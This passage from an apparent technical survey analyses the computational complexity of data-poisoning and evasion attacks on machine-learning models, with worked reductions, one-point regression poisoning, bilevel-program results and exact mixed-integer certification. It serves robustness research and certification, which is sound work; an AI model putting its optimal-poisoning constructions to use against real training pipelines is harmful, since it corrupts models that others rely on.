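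### Flipping labels for a linear classifier

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers an attacker who can only flip training labels and wants one target input to get a chosen label. It defines the robustness of the training set as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target the attacker's label. The paper's reduction from vertex cover uses one input feature for each network point and one extra feature. The triangle gives these data:

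| Example | Input | Clean label |
|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | − |
| Point 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | − |
| Point 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | − |
| Line 1–2 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | + |
| Line 2–3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | + |
| Line 1–3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | + |
| Target | (0, 0, 0, 1) | not in the training set; the attacker wants − |

Suppose first that the classifier has no constant term, so its score is w·x. The target gets the label "−" only if the fourth weight is negative. In that case, the score for line 1–2, which is w₁ + w₂ + w₄, can be positive only if w₁ or w₂ is positive. But a positive w₁ gives point 1 the label "+", so the attacker has to flip that label. For every line, the attacker must therefore flip the label of a point at one of its ends or flip the line's own label, which also takes one flip. The minimum number of flips is the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is two for the triangle. After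 flipping points 1 and 2, the weights (3, 3, −1, −1) fit all the labels and give the target a score of −1.

The printed proof has a gap because it allows a constant term b. If point 1 keeps its label, then w₁ + b is negative, which does not imply the proof's next step, that w₁ itself is negative. For example, if all four weights are 9 and b = −10, each point scores −1, each line scores 17 and the target scores −1. This classifier fits all the clean labels and gives the target the attacker's label, so the attacker needs no flips, even though the smallest vertex cover has two points.

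Adding copies of the origin (0, 0, 0, 0) to the training set, one for each point in the network and all with the label "+", repairs the proof. The score at the origin is b, so b cannot be negative unless the attacker flips every copy, which takes more flips than a vertex cover. With b at least zero, any point that keeps its label has a negative weight, and the original argument works. For the triangle, b = 0.5 with the weights (3, 3, −1, −1) fits all the labels after two flips. The claim of NP-completeness, which remains in the version published in March 2026, is therefore correct.

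The hardness of label flipping also follows from an older result. Johnson and Preparata proved in 1978 that it is NP-hard to find the linear classifier with the fewest training errors among those whose boundary passes through the origin. We can turn any such problem into a label-flipping attack by adding one feature that is 0 on every training example and 1 on the target. Changing this feature's weight can give the target either label without changing any training score, so the minimum number of flips the attack needs equals the minimum number of errors on the original data.

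In this version the attack is hard because noisy data are hard to fit. The repaired vertex-cover proof shows that the attack is hard even when a linear classifier can fit all the clean labels, for instance with the weights (−1, −1, −1, 3) and b = 0.5. The older problem of minimizing errors is easy on such data, because a linear program can confirm that the minimum is zero. It becomes NP-hard when one additional input must also get a particular label.

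As with nearest neighbours, the problem is hard only if the number of features can grow. With two features, straight lines can assign two labels to 1,000 points in at most 999,002 ways, so a computer can try them all.

The definition only requires that some linear classifier fit the poisoned labels, but a particular learner may return a different one. For example, suppose the data has one input feature, with an example at 0 labelled "−" and an example at 10 labelled "+", and the attacker wants a target at 4 labelled "+". A boundary at 3 fits both examples and labels the target "+", so under the definition the attacker needs no flips. A support vector machine puts the boundary at 5, as far as possible from both examples, and labels the target "−".

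The definition can also overstate the number of flips needed, because when no linear classifier fits the clean data perfectly, it requires some flips even for a target that already gets the attacker's label. In the same paper's experiments, classifiers were trained on data with flipped labels, chosen by the paper's tool for bounding robustness. Targets then got the attacker's desired label about 17% of the time on a set of handwritten digits and almost always on a set of tweets. The NP-hardness proof is about whether a suitable classifier exists, so it does not establish how hard it is to attack a specific training procedure.

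### Deleting points from a least-squares regression

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a class. It uses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between the predictions and the training labels.

With one feature and a line through the origin, the least-squares slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². An attacker who wants to make a positive slope negative by deleting as few points as possible should delete those with the largest products. For example, the points (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, −1) have products of 3, 2 and −3, so the slope is 2/14. Deleting (1, 3) changes it to −1/13. To get the slope below some other value s, the attacker deletes the points with the largest values of x(y − sx) instead.

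*Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) studies the same question for regressions with several features, where the attacker tries to change the sign of one coefficient. It shows how to estimate the answer in polynomial time when the number of features is fixed and the attacker may delete fractions of individual points.

Deletion becomes NP-hard when there are many features and the attacker has several predictions to control. A simple proof uses a land survey. Suppose satellite readings put the heights of three places, A, B and C, at 1, 2 and 3 metres. Each of three more records wrongly lists a fourth place, H, as level with a different one of these places. The regression coefficients are the four heights, and each reading or record is a training example. The examples conflict, so the least-squares fit is a compromise, with A at 1.5 metres, B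 at 2, C at 2.5 and H at 2.

An attacker wants the regression to give exactly 1, 2 and 3 metres for A, B and C. Deleting the record that links H to A gives 1, 2.25 and 2.75. Also deleting the record that links H to C gives the target values, so the attacker needs two deletions.

The same construction works for any network with three marked points. Each line becomes a record of zero height difference, and each marked point has its own satellite reading. If the regression reproduces all three readings exactly, every place's fitted height must equal the average of its neighbours' heights, which is only possible if all connected places have the same height. The attacker must therefore delete records so that no two marked points remain connected, and any such cut is enough. Deleting a satellite reading doesn't help, because the averaging condition would still hold.

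Finding the smallest cut that separates three marked points is NP-hard, so this attack is too. With only two marked points, the problem is standard minimum cut, which has fast algorithms. The attack remains NP-hard even if each fitted height may differ from its target by up to 1/(20n) metres, where n is the number of points in the network, because the attacker still has to separate the marked points.

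### Altering examples behind a bagged vote

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* identifies finding the smallest set of training examples that reaches more than half of the sub-classifiers as an NP-hard covering problem. This comes closer to a proof that the attack on bagging is NP-hard than the paper's integer program, which does not settle the question.

A short reduction from vertex cover fills the gap. It uses the paper's assumption that an attacker who alters one training example fully controls every sub-classifier trained on it. For the triangle, each point becomes a training example, and each line becomes a sub-classifier trained on the examples at its two ends. Two more sub-classifiers train on unrelated examples. We assume that all five give a test input the correct label.

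The attacker needs three of the five votes. Altering the example for point 1 changes the votes of the sub-classifiers for lines 1–2 and 1–3. Altering the examples for two points changes all three line votes, so the smallest successful attack has two alterations, which is also the size of the smallest vertex cover.

In general, a network with m lines needs m − 1 extra sub-classifiers, and the attacker needs m votes. Altering an example of an extra sub-classifier gains one vote. As long as some line is uncovered, altering the example at one of its ends gains at least one vote, so the attacker loses nothing by altering only examples at network points. The minimum number of alterations therefore equals the size of the smallest vertex cover. Attacking a whole test set is at least as hard, because a test set can consist of one input.

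Unlike the nearest-neighbour attack, this one is hard even with a single target, because the sub-classifiers' training samples overlap. If each inserted example reached only one sub-classifier, the attacker could work out how many insertions are needed by counting votes. For example, if 60 sub-classifiers vote for the correct label and 40 for another, the attacker needs to switch 11 votes to the other label, which would take 11 insertions.

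The assumption makes sense for a certificate, which has to cover the worst case after an alteration. But it gives the attacker more power than real training would, since altering one example among thousands rarely lets an attacker dictate a model's output. The reduction also chooses which examples each sub-classifier gets, whereas ordinary bagging draws them at random.

### Setting a linear regression with one point

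Poisoning a linear regression is easy if the attacker can insert a point with any values. For example, a line through the origin fitted to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) has slope 1, because the products xy and the squares x² both add up to 5. Adding the point (1, −11) changes these sums to −6 and 6, so the slope becomes −1.

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, shows that one poisoned point is enough to make least-squares regression return any coefficients the attacker wants, for any number of features. The method uses the gradient of half the squared error, which is (α·x − y)x at coefficients α for an example with input x and label y. The regression returns α when the gradients of all the examples sum to zero.

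1. Choose the desired coefficients α.
2. Add up the gradients of the genuine examples at α, and call the negative of this sum g.
3. Insert an example with the input g and the label α·g − 1. Its gradient at α is (α·g − α·g + 1)g = g, which cancels the sum of the others.

In the example with a desired slope of −1, the genuine gradients are −2 and −8, so the inserted point needs a gradient of g = 10. The point (10, −11) has this gradient, and inserting it changes the slope to −105/105 = −1. The point (1, −11) also has a gradient of 10 and works equally well.

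The calculation takes one pass over the data and gives the optimal attack, since any change requires at least one insertion. Because the coefficients determine every prediction, the attacker can also control many predictions at once. With 100 coefficients, one point can set the predictions for 100 targets to any values, provided that no target is a weighted sum of the others.

The land survey shows how much the attacker's power matters, even when the learner and the goal stay the same. Reaching heights of 1, 2 and 3 metres for A, B and C took two deletions, and in a large network finding the fewest deletions needed is NP-hard. If the attacker can instead insert a record, the method above constructs one that puts A exactly 3 metres below C. Adding that record makes the regression return the same heights.

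Limits on the inserted values can rule out a single-point attack, as Hoang notes for images, whose pixels must lie between 0 and 255. Suppose that both numbers in each inserted point must stay between −2 and 2, the largest values in the genuine data. At a slope of −1, such a point can have a gradient of at most 1, which (1, −2) achieves. The attacker needs a total gradient of 10, so the best attack inserts ten copies of (1, −2). This attack is still easy to compute, but it requires five times as many false points as genuine ones.

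### The same learner under both attacks

Evasion against a linear regression is also easy. An attacker who can move an input by up to ε in L2 distance can change the prediction by at most ε times the length of the coefficient vector. *On Exact Solutions of the Inner Optimization Problem of Adversarial Robustness* (2022) shows how to find the worst input change, either in closed form or by solving an easy optimisation problem, for linear regression and several other models, including matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a table.

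The table lists these evasion results, and those for classifiers, alongside the poisoning results. The label "NP-hard" applies when the number of features or training examples can grow.

| Learner | Evasion, one input | Easy poisoning problems | NP-hard poisoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | One division | Fewest label flips for one target, with a fixed number of features | The same problem with any number of features |
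| 1-nearest neighbour | One convex program per stored point of another class | Capturing one target, or checking whether one insertion captures all of them | Capturing the most targets with one insertion |
| Linear regression | One formula | Setting all the coefficients with one unrestricted insertion | Fewest deletions that set three predictions |
| Ensemble | NP-complete for sums of decision trees | Changing one prediction when training samples don't overlap | Changing one prediction when training samples overlap |

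The evasion and poisoning problems in the nearest-neighbour row have different goals, so the row doesn't show that poisoning is harder in general. The evasion attacker changes one input, while the poisoning attacker in the hard problem tries to capture as many targets as possible. With one target, poisoning is easier than evasion, since the attacker only has to insert a point on top of that target.

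Evasion also becomes harder with many inputs if the attacker has to add the same change δ to all of them and wants to change as many labels as possible. Suppose the inputs are far apart, and each has two stored points nearby, one of its own class and one of another. An input's label changes when δ brings it closer to the second point, which is a linear condition on δ. By choosing the stored points, we can produce any list of linear conditions that all fail at δ = 0. The attacker then has to satisfy as many of them as possible. Vartanian and colleagues credit the NP-hardness of this problem for general linear conditions to Amaldi and Kann (1995), and adapt that proof for their own. The problem stays NP-hard when all the conditions fail at δ = 0. Evasion and poisoning against a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier are therefore both easy for one input and NP-hard for many.

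For linear classifiers with two labels, evasion is still easier than poisoning when the same change δ is applied to every input. The change adds the same amount, w·δ, to each input's score, so the attacker only has to compare the largest possible increase with the largest possible decrease and choose the one that changes more predicted labels. This is easy even for a million inputs, whereas finding the fewest training-label flips is NP-hard for a single target.

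## Poisoning when training is itself an optimisation problem

Textbooks usually define a learner by the loss it minimises. A poisoning attack on such a learner is a bilevel program, which is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it:

- Upper level: the attacker chooses a data set D′ within budget b of D so that the trained parameters θ do as much damage J(θ) as possible.
- Lower level: the learner chooses the θ that minimises its loss L(D′, θ).

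Zhao and colleagues write indiscriminate attacks in this form and adapt the form to targeted and backdoor attacks. The attacker moves first and must anticipate the learner's response. The complexity of the attack depends on how we model that response. Poisoning stays in NP if training is a program that stops after a set number of steps, but it can reach the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the learner always finds the exact minimum of a difficult loss.

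### A training run of fixed length

In practice, neural network training stops after a set number of steps, whether or not the loss has reached its minimum. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the trained parameters as θ = M(D), where M fixes the starting parameters, the order of the examples and all other settings. A poisoned example replaces the original in the same batch. There is then no lower-level optimisation problem to solve, so the first section's argument that poisoning is in NP applies.

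This argument requires arithmetic of limited precision. In a network with two weights, u and v, that predicts uvx, each gradient step multiplies up to three weights together, so in exact arithmetic the number of decimal places can roughly triple at every step. After 40 steps, writing down one weight could take 10¹⁹ digits. Ordinary training avoids this by rounding every number to 32 bits or fewer.

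The problem's complexity also depends on which random seeds D′ has to work for. If there are 20 listed seeds, checking D′ takes 20 training runs and the problem stays in NP. If D′ has to work for every possible seed, the problem is to decide whether there is a D′ for which the attack succeeds on every seed, which has the form of a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Some attacks on a fixed training run are as hard as anything in NP, even if the run is a single gradient step on a linear classifier. If the weights start at zero and training uses the hinge loss, as support vector machines do, one step makes the weights proportional to the sum of the "+" inputs minus the sum of the "−" inputs. For the triangle from the previous section, the three points become the training inputs (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), all labelled "−", and a fourth input, (0, 0, 0,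 1), is labelled "+". Each line becomes a target, such as (1, 1, 0, 1) for line 1–2. Every target has a negative score, which turns positive only if the attacker flips the label of a point on at least one end of its line. Getting the label "+" for all three targets takes two flips, the size of the smallest vertex cover, and the same construction works for any network of points.

Sosnin and colleagues compute optimal attacks by writing the data changes, every training step and the final test as one mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The program has one yes-or-no variable per training example to record whether the attacker altered it. It also has one for each ReLU, for every example at every step, to record whether the ReLU is on. A network with 100 ReLUs, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 32, would need 3.2 million of these ReLU variables, compared with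 100 for an evasion attack on the finished network. The weights are also unknowns, so the constraints multiply unknowns together. A full solution gives the best attack and proves that no other attack within the budget does more damage. So far the method has given exact answers only for small linear models.

### A convex learner with a single solution

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients to the squared error. For a line through the origin with slope w, the loss is the sum of (wx − y)² over the training points plus λw², where λ is a positive constant. As a function of w, this is a bowl with one lowest point, so w is the learner's answer exactly when the derivative is zero:

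(Σx² + λ)w = Σxy

Suppose that the genuine points are (1, 1) and (2, 2) and that λ = 1. The equation is then 6w = 5, and the slope is 5/6. An attacker can insert one point with the label −2 and any x from 0 to 10, and wants the lowest possible slope. As a bilevel program, the attack is:

minimise w over x, where w minimises (w − 1)² + (2w − 2)² + (xw + 2)² + w²

Replacing the inner minimisation with its zero-derivative condition gives an ordinary problem:

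minimise w over x, subject to (6 + x²)w = 5 − 2x

The best choice is x = 6, which gives a slope of −1/6. Moving the point to x = 10 gives only about −0.14, because a distant point with a label of −2 pulls the slope back towards zero.

With more features, the condition becomes a system of linear equations, (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. A computer can solve this system in polynomial time, so poisoning ridge regression is in NP, provided the attacker's numbers have a limited number of digits. Replacing the inner problem with these equations leaves products of unknowns such as x²w, which make the remaining problem nonconvex. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. According to *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks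 on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026), it could solve only toy examples to proven optimality.

Costa and colleagues themselves study logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability with the S-shaped sigmoid function. Their attacker inserts a fixed number of examples with preset labels, chooses their features between 0 and 1, and tries to maximise the loss on the clean training data. A penalty again guarantees a single minimiser, so a zero-gradient condition can replace the lower level. This condition contains a sigmoid for every example, which they remove in two steps:

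1. Introduce a new unknown α for each example, which should equal the sigmoid of the example's signed score θ.
2. Use the fact that ln(1 + e^θ) + α ln α + (1 − α) ln(1 − α) − αθ is never negative, and is zero only when α is the sigmoid of θ. Requiring the sum of these gaps to be at most zero forces every α to its correct value.

The zero-gradient condition makes the products αθ sum to −2λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector. The requirement on the sum is therefore convex, and the only remaining nonconvex constraints involve products of two unknowns.

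A solver can handle such products better when given a limit on the size of each factor. Setting all coefficients to zero gives a loss of ln 2 per example. The penalty at the minimum cannot exceed the total loss with zero coefficients, so with 1,000 examples and λ = 1, the coefficient vector is at most √693 ≈ 26.3 long. On eight data sets, the reformulation by Costa and colleagues gave much tighter limits on how much damage any attack could do, but proving that a particular attack was optimal remained difficult.

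For logistic regression, the exact coefficients are usually irrational, so a computer can only approximate them. The argument for membership in NP therefore works only if the goal allows some tolerance, such as "a loss of at least 50, give or take 0.001".

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* applies a similar idea to support vector machines.

The 2024 paper rewrites label flipping exactly as a mixed-integer linear program. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) builds a similar program for attacks on input features. Both methods extend to neural networks through the neural tangent kernel, a formula that describes how extremely wide networks train. Sosnin and colleagues point out that the formula is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so guarantees for real networks may be incomplete.

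A polynomial-time attack can still take far too long to run. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) notes that attacks that differentiate through the optimality conditions solve a linear system, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, that is about 10²⁷ operations, roughly eight million times the 1.2 × 10²⁰ used by the training run in the first section.

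### A learner that finds the exact minimum of a hard problem

For a neural network, a zero gradient doesn't prove that the loss is at its lowest, because the training may have stopped in a local dip. Confirming that θ is a true minimiser means comparing it with every other parameter setting θ′. If the learner always returns a true minimiser, the attacker's question becomes:

Are there a D′ and a θ such that θ satisfies the goal G and, for every θ′, L(D′, θ) ≤ L(D′, θ′)?

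This has second-level form if the parameters have a limited number of bits and a computer can evaluate the loss quickly.

In the question above, the attacker picks θ when several settings tie for the lowest loss. Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya (2024), in *Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs*, call this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, ties are broken against the attacker, so every minimiser must satisfy G. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) uses the optimistic version for an attack that shifts the training labels of a regression within a total budget.

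Whether the attacker is optimistic or pessimistic can change how many labels must be flipped. In the earlier training set, an example at 0 is labelled "−", an example at 10 is labelled "+", and the attacker wants a target at 4 to be labelled "+". A learner that minimises training errors could place the boundary anywhere between 0 and 10. An optimistic attacker needs no flips, because a boundary at 3 already labels the target "+". A pessimistic attacker needs to flip the label at 0, because a linear classifier that labels both 0 and 10 as "+" must do the same for 4. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* uses an optimistic definition of robustness.

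The pessimistic question is whether there is a D′ such that every θ either satisfies G or has a higher loss than some θ′. Written this way, the question has an extra quantifier, "some θ′", which the attacker can remove by supplying one minimiser θ* as a benchmark. Every θ must then either have a higher loss than θ*, or have the same loss and satisfy G. Both versions therefore belong to the second level.

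Ties matter especially for networks that can fit their training data perfectly. Doron-Arad (2025), in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, notes that a perfect fit is always possible with real-valued parameters and more hidden neurons than training examples. The lowest loss is then zero, so evaluating the loss once is enough to check that θ reaches it. If a perfect fit is also possible at limited precision for every allowed D′, the optimistic question no longer needs its "for every" quantifier and is in NP. The pessimistic question still needs it, because the attacker has to rule out every perfectly fitting network that fails G.

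### The hardness of exact training

Researchers have known since 1988 that training neural networks exactly is NP-hard. Doron-Arad surveys later results for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Deciding whether the training loss can fall below a given limit is NP-hard even with a single hidden neuron. A separate result establishes NP-hardness even with two input features. Deciding whether a perfect fit exists is NP-hard once there are two hidden neurons.

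Training these networks exactly with real-valued parameters is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Researchers conjecture that this problem lies outside NP, since a solution may have no short description. The second-level form above doesn't directly apply to these networks, because its "there is" and "for every" would range over real numbers.

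Doron-Arad proves that discrete training, in which each parameter comes from a finite list, is not in NP for deep networks. The result holds even with one input, one output, a training set of fixed size and weights of −1, 0 or 1. It depends on two unproven assumptions: the Constructive Univariate Radical Conjecture, a statement about computing with polynomials, and the widely believed claim that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems quickly.

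The proof works because numbers inside a deep network can grow too large to write down. Squaring 2 a hundred times gives a number with about 10³⁰ binary digits, so even checking a proposed set of weights may be infeasible. Ordinary computer arithmetic would overflow long before reaching numbers this large. The networks in the proof use activation functions that multiply and divide. Doron-Arad acknowledges that these are non-standard and leaves open whether ReLU networks behave the same way.

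These results also limit how well the second-level form describes real attacks. If exact training is intractable, no practical learner can do it on every data set, so an attacker faces the fixed training run instead.

### General results on bilevel programs

A bilevel linear program has linear objectives and constraints at both levels. Jeroslow proved in 1985 that solving one is NP-hard. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (Buchheim, 2023) proved that the decision version is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete. The decision version remains NP-complete with a single upper-level variable, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of lower-level variables is fixed.

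Whole-number variables raise the complexity. Jeroslow showed that bilevel linear programs with only 0-or-1 variables are complete for the second level, meaning they belong to it and are as hard as any problem in it. In July 2026, Sugishita and Carvalho proved the same for general integers in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, settling a question that had been open for over 40 years. Completeness holds even when every number in the problem is −1, 0 or 1 and the program's two levels have directly opposed objectives.

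Sugishita and Carvalho also show that the extra hardness comes from the lower level. If the number of lower-level variables is fixed, the lower-level problem can be solved in polynomial time and the bilevel program drops to NP-complete. Fixing the number of upper-level variables does not reduce the hardness when they can be any integers, because one long integer can encode many yes-or-no choices. In poisoning, the hardness therefore depends more on the size of the learner's problem than on the number of values the attacker controls.

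Polynomial objectives come closer to neural network losses, because they can have many local minima. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) prove that bilevel programs with polynomials of degree at most five are hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if every lower-level variable must stay between 0 and 1. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a range contains a whole number that no selection from a given list of whole numbers adds up to. For the list 1, 2, 5 and the range 3 to 4, the answer is yes, because no selection adds up to 4. In the bilevel program, the upper-level variables represent a number in the range, and the lower-level problem is to find the selection whose sum is closest to it. The answer is yes if, for some number in the range, even the closest sum is not equal to it.

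This proof covers only the optimistic version, because it leaves a tie that must be broken in the upper level's favour. Bolte and colleagues also could not extend it to convex lower-level problems. They note that a strongly convex lower level, as in ridge regression, essentially reduces to an equation.

Grüne and Wulf (2023) explain in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems in Bilevel and Robust Optimization* that no mixed-integer program of polynomial size can describe a problem that is complete for the second level, unless NP equals that level. For poisoning problems this hard, the single large program that Sosnin and colleagues use for a fixed training run would therefore not be available.

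Grüne and Wulf prove second-level completeness for many problems in which one player deletes items to spoil another player's solution. In one example, the first player removes points from a network so that the second cannot find a large group of points that are all joined to each other. Deleting training examples to spoil a learner's fit has a similar structure, but training a neural network is not among the 25 basic problems they list.

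### From bilevel programs back to poisoning

The fact that poisoning is a bilevel program does not prove that it is NP-hard. Bilevel programs are NP-hard in general, but those that arise from poisoning may be an easy subclass. Hoang's attack on least-squares regression, described in the previous section, solves a bilevel program in one pass over the data. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes finding the best poisoned items as "typically equivalent to an NP-complete problem", but whether this is true depends on the learner and on what the attacker may change.

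The same caution applies to the second level, because there appears to be no published proof that poisoning an exactly trained neural network is hard for it. Marro and Lombardi's second-level result concerns training a network to be robust, which is the defender's problem. Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya come close by proving second-level hardness when the lower level minimises a convex quadratic function over whole numbers. Least-squares regression with whole-number coefficients has this form, but the upper level in their problem can have linear constraints that don't correspond to a poisoning budget.

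A direct proof is possible for a very simple learner. Suppose the learner trains a single neuron, a linear classifier whose weights are all +1 or −1, and always returns weights with the fewest training errors. The attacker can flip labels only on the examples it contributed. The proof starts from a standard second-level problem, which is to decide whether a formula with two groups of variables, s and t, has a setting of s that makes it false for every t.

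In the training set below for the formula (s or t) and (s or not t), a weight of +1 stands for "true", and the extra variable v determines the target's label.

| Example | Input (constant, s, t, v) | Clean label | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (1, 0, 0, 0) | + | 2 |
| Attacker's example | (0, 1, 0, 0) | + | 2 |
| First clause | (2, 1, 1, −1) | + | 2 |
| Second clause | (2, 1, −1, −1) | + | 2 |
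| Switch | (0, 0, 0, 1) | + | 1 |
| Target | (0, 0, 0, 2) | not in the training set; the attacker wants − | – |

If the constant has weight +1, the classifier labels a clause example "+" exactly when its clause is true or v is false. On the clean data, a classifier with every weight set to +1 makes no errors. Any error-free classifier must have v = +1, so it labels the target "+".

Now the attacker flips both copies of its example, so fitting them requires s to be false. One of the two clauses then fails whatever the value of t. Keeping v at +1 causes at least two errors, whether the learner misclassifies a clause, the constant or the attacker's example. Changing v to −1 causes only one error, on the switch, so the learner makes that change and the target gets the label "−".

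The construction works for any formula whose clauses have three options each, if the constant in the clause examples is 3 instead of 2. The attack succeeds exactly when some setting of s makes the formula false for every t, regardless of how the learner breaks ties. If the attacker gives the two copies of an example different labels, this only lets the learner choose that variable's value, which never helps the attacker. Poisoning this learner is therefore complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

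The proof depends on restricting which labels the attacker can flip, since otherwise the attacker could just flip the label of the switch. It also relies on one-bit weights and a loss that counts errors, so it does not cover networks with real-valued weights and a smooth loss.

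## How close practical attacks come to the optimum

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest effective budget, but the true minimum could be far lower. To measure the gap, researchers need an exact solver, or at least a proof that every attack below some budget fails. They have exact solvers for evasion on small networks, but for the hard poisoning problems they have exact answers for a few small models and loose bounds for somewhat larger ones.

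### Gradient attacks on a finished model

Most heuristic evasion attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, the direction in which a small change to x raises the model's error fastest. The fast gradient method moves each input number up or down by ε, according to the sign of its gradient entry. This method is optimal for a linear classifier. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and a score of 20, it lowers both input numbers by the same amount and reaches the boundary at ε = 20/7, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

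In a ReLU network, the gradient describes only the linear piece that contains x. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the input back within ε of the original whenever a step goes too far. It can still get stuck at a point where every small step makes the attack worse, even though a better adversarial example exists elsewhere within ε.

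Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, or about as much computation as three runs of the model. A 100-step attack therefore takes as much computation as about 300 runs, however many linear pieces the network has.

### Heuristic evasion compared with exact distances

Marro and Lombardi compared seven heuristic attacks with MIPVerify, a solver that finds the closest adversarial example exactly. Six of the attacks use gradients, and the seventh just adds random noise. They tested the attacks on about 2,250 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For each data set they used nine networks, one for each combination of three designs and three training methods.

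For each image, Marro and Lombardi kept the closest adversarial example that any of the seven attacks found. On average, it was 4.09% further from the original image than the true optimum on MNIST and 2.21% further on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the figures were 4.65% and 2.04%. Most of these differences would be too small to record in an ordinary image file, which has 256 brightness levels. The heuristic and exact distances differed by less than one level for 98% of the CIFAR-10 images and 80% of the MNIST images.

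The exact distances take far more computation. Together with the slower heuristic runs and some tests, they took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or roughly one hour on one processor core for each pair of image and network. With faster settings, the heuristic attacks took about eight hours in total on a desktop with a graphics card.

Marro and Lombardi used networks with only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters to make exact solutions feasible. Even with standard training, these networks classified at most 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the result may not hold for accurate modern classifiers.

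The averages also exclude the images for which the solver failed to reach the optimum, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. Images that are hard for the solver may also be hard for the heuristics. If the heuristics overestimated the distance by 50% on the excluded MNIST images, the average overestimate would rise from 4.1% to about 9.6%.

### How large a network exact verifiers can handle

Exact verifiers determine whether any input within ε of x gets a different label. They usually start by computing a range for the input of each ReLU. A ReLU is always on if its whole range is positive and always off if its whole range is negative. When the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the verifier uses branch and bound, which picks an undecided ReLU and solves the "on" and "off" cases separately.

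With k undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ cases, or about a million for k = 20 and 10¹⁸ for k = 60. The number of undecided ReLUs therefore matters more than the number of parameters. A smaller ε leaves fewer ReLUs undecided, so a verifier may handle a large network at a tiny ε but fail on a much smaller network at a larger ε.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between such tools. The 2025 contest had 25 sets of problems, each with a total time limit of at most six hours, so a set of 100 problems could allow 3.6 minutes for each. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and none for a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. A tool that reported a violation had to supply an input that demonstrated it.

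α,β-CROWN, which ranked first of seven tools, computes ranges on a graphics processor and combines them with branch and bound. The problem sets included the aircraft collision-avoidance networks from *Reluplex*, which have 300 ReLUs each, and a set named after VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. At least four tools entered the VGG-16 set, but they did not necessarily solve its problems within the time limit.

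This is consistent with the much smaller sizes in Marro and Lombardi's experiment. A contest problem fixes one ε and is often easy to decide when that ε is far from the true distance. Finding the exact distance requires answers for ε just below and just above it, where rough ranges are least likely to settle the question.

### A whole training run as one optimisation problem

Sosnin and colleagues extend the same approach to poisoning. Their mixed-integer program, introduced in the previous section, has four groups of constraints:

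1. **Data.** Each training example has a variable s that is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 otherwise, and these variables may add up to at most the budget. If the clean label y is 0 or 1, the poisoned label ỹ must satisfy y(1 − s) ≤ ỹ ≤ y(1 − s) + s. With s = 0 this forces ỹ = y, and with s = 1 it allows either label. Limits on the features work similarly, with each feature free to move by at most εs.
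2. **Training.** At every step, the new weights equal the old weights minus the learning rate times the average gradient of the batch. Further constraints compute this gradient from the poisoned data and the current weights.
3. **Switches.** The hinge loss needs a yes-or-no variable, as each ReLU does, because it is zero for examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin.
4. **Test.** Another yes-or-no variable records the final model's label for each test example, and the solver maximises the number of wrong labels.

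The solver computes lower and upper bounds on the damage an optimal attack can do. Any poisoned data set it finds is a real attack, so the damage from that data set is a lower bound. For the upper bound, the solver relaxes the problem by letting the yes-or-no variables take any value between 0 and 1. It then splits the problem into cases until the two bounds meet.

The relaxation can be loose. Suppose a ReLU's input t lies between −3 and 5. The constraints on its output z and switch a are z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, z ≤ 5a and z ≤ t + 3(1 − a). If a must be 0 or 1, z equals ReLU(t). But the relaxation also allows fractional values of a, and at t = 0 with a = 3/8, z can be as high as 1.875, although the true output is 0. If t lay between −0.3 and 0.5 instead, the largest error would be only 0.1875.

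This is a bigger problem for poisoning than for evasion, where the network's weights are known. In poisoning, uncertainty about the data makes the weights uncertain after the first training step, which widens the ranges at the second step, and so on.

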